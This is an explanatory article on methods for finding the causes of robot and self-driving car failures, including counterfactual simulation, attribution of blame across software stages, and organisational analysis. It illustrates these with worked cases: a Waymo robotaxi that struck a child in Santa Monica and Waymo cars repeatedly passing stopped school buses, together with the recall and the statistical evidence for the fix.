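Investigators can test whether one stage of a robot's software contributed to a crash by replacing that stage's output with ground truth and running the rest of the software as before. If the robot then avoids the crash, the stage's error was probably a necessary cause. This is easiest in simulation, where the true position of every object is available.

Replacing one method with another may not show what caused a crash. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) explains why for software that combines sensor readings. The crash may disappear because something else changed between the runs, or it may still happen because the substitute is also bad. The researchers therefore held the other influences fixed and used a substitute that always picked the sensor reading closest to the truth.

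In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) searched for simulated failures that they could attribute to one module of Pylot, an open-source driving system. They counted a failure only if that module made errors and all the others worked correctly. Their method found about 217 such failures, while the best existing method they tested found 79. They could not attribute to a single module 47 of the 98 failures from one existing test generator and 190 of the 265 from another.

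An error that investigators find is not necessarily the cause of a failure. In the same experiments, planning errors of half a metre led the whole system to fail only 31 per cent of the time.

### An invented crash, rerun 100 times

In an invented example, a robotaxi hits a cyclist, and investigators rebuild the scene in a simulator. They run the simulation 100 times with small random differences in sensor noise and timing.

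| What the investigators correct | Reruns that end in a crash |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 |
| Object positions | 15 |
| Object positions and predictions | 2 |

These results support the claim that wrong positions contributed to most of the simulated crashes. If the investigators reuse the same random differences in the corrected runs, at most 15 of the 80 crashes can still happen with true positions, so the correction prevents at least 65 of them, or 81 per cent. If the court accepted the simulation, this would favour a claimant who had to show that the position errors more likely than not caused the crash.

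The results do not show why the positions were wrong. Fog, a miscalibrated camera or bad training labels could each produce the same figures. The results also do not show that a better detector would have prevented 65 crashes, because no real detector is perfect. They do not rule out the planner as a cause, either. A more cautious planner might have avoided the cyclist despite the wrong positions, but the investigators did not test one.

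The number of crashes attributed to wrong positions and to wrong predictions depends on which error the investigators correct first. If they correct only the predictions, giving the planner everyone's true future path but leaving the current positions wrong, 30 reruns end in a crash, not the 65 expected if positions accounted for 65 crashes and predictions for 13.

| Order of correction | Credit to positions | Credit to predictions | Crashes that remain |
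|---|---|---|---|
| Positions first | 65 | 13 | 2 |
| Predictions first | 28 | 50 | 2 |

The credit changes with the order of the corrections because either one alone would have prevented many of the same crashes. Separately, they prevent 65 and 50 crashes, a total of 115, but together they prevent only 78. At least 37 crashes are therefore in both counts, and the correction applied first gets the credit for them.

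One common solution, the Shapley value, averages over the possible orders and attributes 46.5 crashes to positions and 31.5 to predictions. This split is fair, but the data do not determine a single true one. Publishing all four crash counts (80, 15, 30 and 2) is more useful because it shows developers that improving either stage would help.

### Counterfactual simulation

Investigators can also change the scene. *ROCAS* (2024) replays an accident in a simulator, then changes both the software's settings and physical factors such as the movements of other road users. Its developers assembled 144 accidents already known to have been caused by wrong settings. Such accidents suit a tool that searches for one thing to change, but a weakness in a trained network may not correspond to any setting.

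The longer a simulation runs after it departs from the real event, the more it depends on assumptions about what other people would do. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes the task of generating the video that a car's camera would have recorded if the car had braked earlier. The method keeps other road users on their recorded course, so it works best for roughly the first second, before they have had time to react. A pedestrian who notices a car braking may stop, speed up or turn back, and the recording of the real event doesn't show which they would have done.

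### The Santa Monica collision

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo robotaxi that had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school turned left and drove north at 17 mph in clear, dry weather. Five vehicles were queueing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. A child got out of the fifth, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large Chevrolet. The robotaxi braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

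The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its preliminary account does not include the impact speed or the moment the software detected the child.

Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the robotaxi detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. The post does not give the human driver's approach speed in the model, but the wording suggests 17 mph.

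The model, called NIEON, represents a driver who is unimpaired and always looking at the source of danger. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, acknowledge that no real driver is always this attentive. Their version of the model also simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever works best. Constant attention and the choice of the best manoeuvre make the model a demanding standard for emergency reactions. But their tests cover only responses to someone else's surprising action, and applying the model sometimes requires expert judgement.

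The answer changes if investigators ask about the robotaxi's approach speed. A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ over a distance $d$ hits an object at a speed given by

$$v_{\text{impact}}^2 = v_{\text{approach}}^2 - 2ad$$

By Waymo's figures, the robotaxi braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before it reached the child, so $2ad = 17^2 - 6^2 = 253$, where $a$ is the deceleration and $d$ is the braking distance. The same braking from the same point would have stopped the car short of the child from any speed below $\sqrt{253}$, or about 15.9 mph. The speed limit in the zone the robotaxi had just left was 15 mph.

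A human driving more slowly could also have avoided the child. The table assumes that both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared and that the human starts braking one second after the child appears. Under these assumptions, the result matches Waymo's figure of 14 mph only if the child appeared about 9 metres ahead.

| Driver | Approach speed | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 17 mph | 6 mph (reported by Waymo) |
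| Attentive human | 17 mph | 14 mph (Waymo's model) |
| Attentive human | 25 mph | 25 mph |
| Attentive human | 15 mph | About 8 mph |
| Attentive human | 13 mph | No collision |
| Robotaxi | 15 mph | No collision |

At the same speed, the robotaxi does much better than the human because it brakes about 0.3 seconds sooner. But a human approaching at 13 mph does better than the robotaxi did at 17. These calculations keep the car's position fixed at the moment the child appeared, whereas a car that had been driving slower for longer would have been further back. The child came from the car's left and had almost reached its right-hand side, so a car arriving even slightly later might have missed her.

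The disagreement is therefore mostly about how a careful driver would have approached the school. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a child running out at school drop-off is an ordinary event that drivers should prepare for. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency is examining whether the robotaxi used appropriate caution. On the other side, KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes a University of San Francisco researcher who says that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit while many human drivers in school zones do not.

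Video from before the child appeared could help show how visible the risk was. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, calls on Waymo to release it. The NTSB has footage from the robotaxi and a school security camera.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model, the Reference Driver, which can represent how a competent person anticipates and avoids danger. The announcement does not include a result for Santa Monica. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), the underlying study, has seven authors, four of whom work at Waymo. The company has released research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can test the model's assumptions. Until someone applies such a model to the robotaxi's approach in Santa Monica, Waymo's 14 mph figure is evidence about the robotaxi's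 braking but not its caution.

### Grouping failures and tracing them to training data

A company with thousands of failure recordings cannot investigate each one in depth. *From Perception Logs to Failure Modes* presents a way to sort them automatically. One AI model uses the images from each failure to generate a description with a likely cause, and a second model groups the descriptions. The researchers applied this method to robot arms, car crashes and indoor navigation.

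They then used the groups to find places where a robot often failed, and collected 40,000 extra training samples there. The robot's failure rate fell from 46 to 18 per cent, but only to 34 per cent when the extra data came from random places. This is good evidence that the groups were useful, but weaker evidence that the suggested causes were right, because knowing where the robot failed may have been enough to reduce the failures.

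Failures that look alike can also have different causes. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) notes that two distinct faults may trigger the same reliability test. Automatically grouping failures is therefore most useful for choosing which ones to investigate.

If investigators suspect the training data, they could remove one demonstration, retrain the policy and see whether it improves. For 120 demonstrations, that means training 120 new policies. CUPID, the method that Agia and colleagues used to find harmful demonstrations for a robot arm, estimates the results without this retraining. The robot makes $m$ attempts, each scored $R_i = 1$ for success or $-1$ for failure. The influence of a demonstration $\xi$ is then approximately

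$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_i\,A_i(\xi)$$

Here $A_i(\xi)$ measures how much more likely the robot's actions in attempt $i$ would become if the demonstration had more weight in training. Suppose its value is 0.2 and 0.3 for two successful attempts, and 0.6 and 0.7 for two failed ones. The demonstration's influence is then $(0.2 + 0.3 - 0.6 - 0.7)/4 = -0.2$. The influence is negative because the demonstration raises the likelihood of the actions in the failed attempts more than those in the successful ones, so removing it should help.

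The ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 attempts in two simulated tasks, and after 50 to 100 in a harder task. An investigator with one accident has only one attempt to score, so the method is much better suited to repeated failures than to a single crash. It also scores each demonstration separately, so if two nearly identical demonstrations produce the same bad habit, removing either one may change little, although removing both would help. The method takes about as much computation as training the policy, and people still have to work out what the harmful demonstrations have in common.

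### Explanations that may not match the network

An end-to-end network has few intermediate results to replace with ground truth, so developers often look instead at its "attention", the internal weights that control how strongly the network draws on each part of its input. They can display these weights as a heat map over the camera image. If the map highlights a parked van just before the car brakes, developers may naturally conclude that the van caused the braking.

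*Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) challenges this reading of the heat map and describes a way to check it. The researchers remove one object at a time from a scene in CARLA, a driving simulator, and measure how the car's behaviour changes. If the car brakes just as hard after a van is removed, the van did not cause the braking, even if the heat map highlighted it.

Investigators can run this check only if they can rebuild the scene precisely, which is difficult after a real crash. Removing an object from a real photograph may also leave an unnatural patch that affects the network. Written explanations of a robot's movements need the same check.

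### CAST: analysing the whole organisation

Nancy Leveson, a systems engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to examine why an organisation failed to prevent an accident. Analysts first define the loss and the hazard, and collect the events without assigning blame. They then draw the "safety control structure", which shows who and what should control the hazard, such as software, operators, managers and regulators, and what information each receives.

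For each part, the analysts work out how its control fell short and why its actions seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, they look for problems that affect several parts, such as poor communication or safety checks that weakened over the years, and recommend changes.

A fictional case from Winfield and colleagues shows why this wider view can matter. An elderly woman called Rose falls at home, and her care robot does not raise the alarm. Disinfectant has probably damaged its sensors, and its wireless connection to the home's alarm system keeps dropping out. Rose has forgotten her alarm bracelet, which would not have worked either because it uses the same connection. The robot detected the connection problem but reported it aloud to Rose, who probably did not understand.

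Winfield and colleagues use why-because analysis on this case. A CAST analyst would also examine problems that new sensors alone would not fix: why the retirement complex told its cleaner to disinfect the robot every week, whether the manufacturer had warned against it, and why nobody who could repair the connection received the alert.

CAST takes time and requires access to internal documents and staff. Two competent analysts may draw different control structures, and the method does not measure how much each weakness contributed. Analysts cannot repeatedly rerun an organisation with one manager replaced, so the evidence for each causal link is usually weaker than evidence from a simulation.

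### Staged accidents in the RoboTIPS project

Investigators of real accidents can seldom confirm that they have found the true cause. RoboTIPS, a British research project, staged mock accidents with people playing the victim and witnesses, so that investigators could practise on real robots. It planned exercises with a care robot, an educational robot and an automated vehicle.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one of a series of simulated accidents, held in February 2024. A warehouse worker, "Paul", wears a powered frame that helps him lift boxes. He argues with a colleague, "Mike", who falls and hurts his back. Paul then resumes work without a supervisor, a box falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious. The two volunteer investigators knew only what type of robot was involved. They inspected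 the scene, interviewed the witnesses and read the exoskeleton's data log.

The investigators soon concluded that they had two accidents to explain. In the log for Paul's injury, every value had dropped to zero, and they took this as proof that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had disconnected the power, but in a real case a fault in the recorder might have produced the same zeros.

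The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that he had not. But they had low confidence in this because an unplanned fault had kept data from the muscle sensors out of the log. The log could also have missed a quick shove, since it took readings only once a second. And it recorded the position of the elbows, so a push from the shoulder with the arms held still might not have appeared.

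The investigators recommended a minimum distance between the wearer and co-workers, a binding rule on stopping work, a design that does not freeze under load when power fails, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors. The exercise shows that people without specialist knowledge of a robot can find a clear technical cause if the log records it. Two accidents and one pair of investigators are too few to estimate how often they would succeed.

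### Hindsight, and the dispute over root causes

After an accident, investigators know which of many signals mattered. In Santa Monica, they now know that the queue of cars hid a child. To judge the robotaxi's behaviour fairly, they have to consider what its sensors and maps could have indicated beforehand, and how often similar queues were passed without an accident.

Investigators can test a proposed rule on uneventful journeys. Suppose Waymo's cars slowed from 17 to 12 mph for 50 metres beside every queue near a school at drop-off time. Each slowdown would add about 2.7 seconds. Even with 1,000 unnecessary slowdowns for every collision prevented, the total delay would be only about 45 minutes. A rule that made cars brake sharply 1,000 times for the same benefit would be harder to justify, because sharp braking could cause other crashes.

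Investigators also disagree about whether to look for a single root cause. Developers have good reason to look for one, because they need to know what to change. On the Ingenuity helicopter's sixth flight, one lost image caused every later image to have the wrong time stamp, which made the helicopter swing back and forth. Engineers could find and repair the timing fault without examining the space agency as an organization.

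Critics of root-cause analysis argue that the chain of causes has no natural end, so investigators partly choose where to stop. They often stop at the person closest to the failure. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for failures they only partly controlled. For example, the NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the Uber crash in Tempe, but replacing her would not have fixed the software's tracking errors or the company's weak oversight.

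A system analysis avoids that mistake, but it can produce too many contributing factors for anyone to know which to address first. If correcting one component reliably prevents the failure across many simulated reruns, developers should repair it without waiting for a full organisational study. They still need the wider analysis to find out why the company's tests missed the fault and whether those tests would miss the next one.

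## A worked case: robotaxis and stopped school buses

When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and drivers must stop and stay stopped. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past buses displaying these signals. Waymo reported no collisions, so NHTSA's crash-reporting order did not require it to disclose the incidents. The early evidence came from journalists and cameras on the buses.

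### Atlanta, September 2025

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo reached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street on the bus's right. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off. The car continued down the road past the stop arm on the bus's left side.

NHTSA learned of this from a media report. It opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October, with one incident on file. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had likely already happened.

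According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. This is plausible for when the car set off, because the stop arm was on the far side of the bus, but less convincing for the end of the manoeuvre, when the car drove along the side with the arm.

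Atlanta's public schools eventually reported six such incidents. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) dates them from May to 11 November 2025.

### Austin checks its cameras

The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District in Texas to review footage from its buses' stop-arm cameras. Bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo's cars, a district police official said, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. But the footage showed 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November. Austin's count may therefore be high partly because its buses had cameras that recorded violations.

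Austin ISD (2025) told Waymo on 20 November that its cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, the director of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had complied with the request, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

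NHTSA followed up on 3 December with a long list of questions in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. For each incident, it requested the exact software version and at least 30 seconds of video before and after the violation. It also requested a synchronised display of the car's planned path and its predictions of other people's movements, which would help to distinguish a failure to detect the stop arm from a bad decision. Finally, it asked what part remote assistance staff played in deciding whether a car could proceed.

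### The cause Waymo gave

Waymo filed recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December 2025. The company attributed the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do.

Waymo's software already had a feature that moved a car out of the way if it was blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus. After the August release, the software could wrongly classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on to clear the way while the school bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

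Engineers call this kind of problem a regression, meaning that a software change breaks something that used to work. Suppose a car moves out of the way whenever it estimates at least a 50 per cent chance that a bus is waiting to get past. If the old predictor gives 10 per cent for a bus loading children, the car stays still. If the new predictor gives 60 per cent for the same bus, the car drives on, although nobody has changed the rule. The new predictor might even be more accurate on average, because buses loading children are a tiny share of the traffic it predicts. A test of the predictor alone could easily miss the problem, which appears only when the car applies the rule to the prediction.

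Waymo says its software update changed the rule so that the cars no longer prioritize getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. This is a sensible fix because it protects against a wrong prediction, whatever causes it. The update also made other changes to the cars' behavior around school buses, so a later fall in violations would not show which change was responsible.

On 22 September, the date of the Atlanta incident, Waymo's monitoring found the first event that the company attributes to the defect. The two may be the same event, but Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph, while NHTSA describes one that stopped. In October, Waymo's engineers traced the cause while analysing an increase in the rate at which cars passed buses. Waymo began installing the fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November, about two months after the faulty release had reached most of the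 fleet.

Waymo's account fits some of the evidence but cannot explain every incident. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect are all dated between 25 September and 14 November, soon after most of the fleet had received the release. But Atlanta's count goes back to May, and an increase in the rate implies that cars had sometimes passed buses before. At least seven of Austin's 19 violations are also not among the 12 citations. Some of these may have had another cause, or Waymo may not have been cited for them.

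### The dispute over the fix and the human comparison

The cars involved in Austin's five violations after 5 November may still have been running the old software. The last violation was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished updating the fleet, so the five do not prove that the fix failed. But the district had good reason to object to Waymo's assurance of 5 November, because Waymo only began installing the update that day.

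An incident on 1 December is stronger evidence, because every affected car should have had the update by then. According to the district's account in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, a Waymo passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. The district concluded that the changes had not resolved the problem.

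Four days later, Waymo announced that it would file a recall but not suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area". KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) quotes this claim but gives no figures to support it. Peña also said that Waymo had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That comparison doesn't measure how often the cars pass school buses illegally, which they can do many times without injuring anyone.

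Human drivers set a low standard. An Austin school transport official put illegal passes by all drivers at a little over 7,000 a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Over a school year of about 36 weeks, that is roughly 194 a week, so Waymo's 1.5 a week before the fix was about 0.8 per cent of the total.

This could be better or worse than human driving, depending on how often Waymo's cars encountered stopped buses. If they made up 2 per cent of the vehicles that encountered one, they broke the law less than half as often as the average vehicle, but if they made up 0.2 per cent, they broke it about four times as often. Waymo could settle the question by publishing the count of its Austin encounters that NHTSA has requested.

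The district also had an objection that would apply even if Waymo's cars did better than human drivers. It was asking Waymo to stay off the roads for about eight hours on school days until the cars obeyed the law, which is a stricter standard than being better than average. However, removing the cars would have helped little if the people who replaced them drove past buses more often.

### 12 January 2026: a wrong answer from a remote assistant

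At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo was coming the other way in clear, dry weather. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the incident (case HWY26FH007), based partly on video.

The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed, and then an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people.

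*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) says that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question. The NTSB gives the order of events but does not say that the cars caused the question. Uncertainty about whether the bus's signals were active might equally have prompted it.

In January, the car stopped for a school bus, waited for a person's answer, and drove on too soon because the answer was wrong. Waymo's recall described a failure that looked the same from the street but was caused by the car's own wrong prediction. The November remedy could therefore have worked as intended and still not prevented this incident.

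The assistant's error does not fully explain the failure either. The NTSB has not established what the assistant could see, how long the decision took or how Waymo had trained its staff for this question. The car apparently needed only one answer to proceed, even though the stop arms were extended. A safer design could require a second person to confirm a "No" whenever the car's software detects a possible stop arm. Cars would then wait longer, mostly behind buses that were not loading children.

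Even careful assistants could cause a steady number of violations. If a fleet sent 300 such questions a week and assistants wrongly cleared the car in 1 in 200 cases, they would cause 1.5 violations a week, the same as Austin's rate before the fix. The question count and error rate are invented, but they illustrate why repairing the driving software may leave the number of violations almost unchanged.

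Other incidents may have had different causes. The Austin transport official said some Waymos did not stop for the bus at all, which does not fit the recall's description of cars that were "stopped or stopping".

| Incident | What the car did | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | Stopped, then drove around the bus | Signals not visible, according to Waymo |
| Incidents covered by the recall | Slowed or stopped, then drove on | Wrong prediction combined with a rule about blocking buses, according to Waymo |
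| Some Austin incidents | Did not stop, according to the district | None specific to these incidents |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Stopped, asked for help, then drove on | Wrong answer from an assistant, according to the NTSB's preliminary account |

The NTSB also knew of a 14 January incident involving a bus on a special-needs route. Its investigation was still open in November 2026, and it had not determined a probable cause.

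### The recall query and the conflicting counts

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened a recall query, RQ26006, to examine whether the November 2025 remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, notes that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than the recall covered.

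Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* adds that the company will answer NHTSA's questions and welcomes further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. Recalls are hard to apply to such software because each one describes a single repair, and the cars may be running much newer software by the time a regulator checks it.

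The published counts differ mainly because they cover different places and periods.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 6 incidents | Atlanta, May to 11 November 2025 |
| 12 citations | Those Waymo linked to the recalled defect, 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| 19 violations | Austin, 19 August to 14 November 2025 |
| 24 citations | Austin, to 12 January 2026 |
| 8 citations | Austin, as listed in NHTSA's recall query |

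The figure of 24 comes from Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall*, an automated news summary and therefore a weak source. The summary also dates the completed fix to 11 December, which conflicts with Waymo's filing. But its total agrees with the other accounts. It mentions videos from 11, 12 and 19 December. Adding these three incidents and those of 1 December and 12 January to the original 19 gives 24. The incident on 14 January would bring the total to 25.

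Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's filing, reports that the agency lists eight Austin citations under "other" incidents. NHTSA keeps both the number of incidents Waymo reported and the overall total confidential, so these eight citations are probably only part of its evidence.

The other counts suggest how large that total is. Austin's first 19 violations and Atlanta's six all happened before 17 November 2025. If NHTSA's count includes all 25, at least 26 incidents must have happened after that date to form a majority, which makes the total at least 51. Only six dated Austin incidents happened between the fix and mid-January. NHTSA may therefore have many more incidents on file, perhaps from Waymo's own monitoring, or it may have left out some of the early ones. Its definition is also broad and includes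 cars that pass while a stop arm is only beginning to extend.

News reports can easily mislead readers by giving the figures of 19 and six beside NHTSA's statement about a majority, because those 25 incidents are evidence of the original problem and don't show whether the completed fix works.

### How many quiet encounters prove a fix

Suppose a repaired fleet meets $n$ stopped buses and passes none of them illegally. The true failure rate $p$ may still be above zero, because the fleet could have been lucky. If the encounters are independent, the chance of no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance at 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate:

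$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a company needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure to show that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Any failure along the way raises the number required.

| Failures observed | Upper limit on the rate | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.0/n$ | 30,000 |
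| 1 | $4.7/n$ | 47,000 |
| 2 | $6.3/n$ | 63,000 |
| 5 | $10.5/n$ | 105,000 |

In January 2026, Peña said that Waymo's cars handled "thousands" of school bus encounters a week across the US, according to Education Week (2026). At an assumed 3,000 a week, 30,000 encounters would take ten weeks. When Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, its whole fleet had been running the fix for less than three weeks, a period that included a school holiday and at least one violation. Road data from the updated fleet could not yet have shown a violation rate below 1 in 10,000. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the fleet would still pass a bus illegally about once every three weeks.

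The calculation also depends on how many of the encounters test the fix. Suppose only 1 encounter in 50 creates a situation where the software might classify the car as blocking the bus. Then 30,000 encounters contain 600 useful tests, and if there are no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate in those situations is 1 in 200. Simulated encounters can supply more of the difficult cases, but they would not reveal a remote assistant's mistake unless real assistants took part. A new software release may also require new tests, since the August release caused a failure in an existing feature.

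Missed failures also weaken the evidence. If monitoring detects only half of all illegal passes, a company needs twice as many encounters without a detected failure to support the same upper limit on its failure rate. Citations are a poor substitute for monitoring because a city without stop-arm cameras may issue very few. The first event in Waymo's recall chronology did not lead to a citation.

The same mathematics can test whether violations in Austin became less frequent. The period from 17 November to 14 January had about 5.3 school weeks, excluding three weeks of holidays. The old rate of 1.5 violations a week would have produced about eight in that time, and the dated incidents add up to six. Even with no improvement, there would be about a 31 per cent chance of six or fewer, so these figures do not show that the fix helped. They do not rule out a modest improvement either, especially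 if Waymo's cars were encountering more buses than before.

Waymo's claim of no citations since March, if complete, is much stronger evidence. There were roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November 2026. With no citations, the upper limit on the citation rate is $3/20$, or 0.15 a week, a tenth of Austin's rate in autumn 2025. Unless Waymo's cars met far fewer buses or the district issued fewer citations, their behaviour in Austin had improved a great deal.

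NHTSA's concern and Waymo's reply can therefore both be correct. The November remedy may not have fixed every cause, and later changes to the software or to remote assistance may have fixed the rest. To find out, NHTSA needs to match each incident after 17 November with the software version the car was running and any question it sent to a remote assistant.
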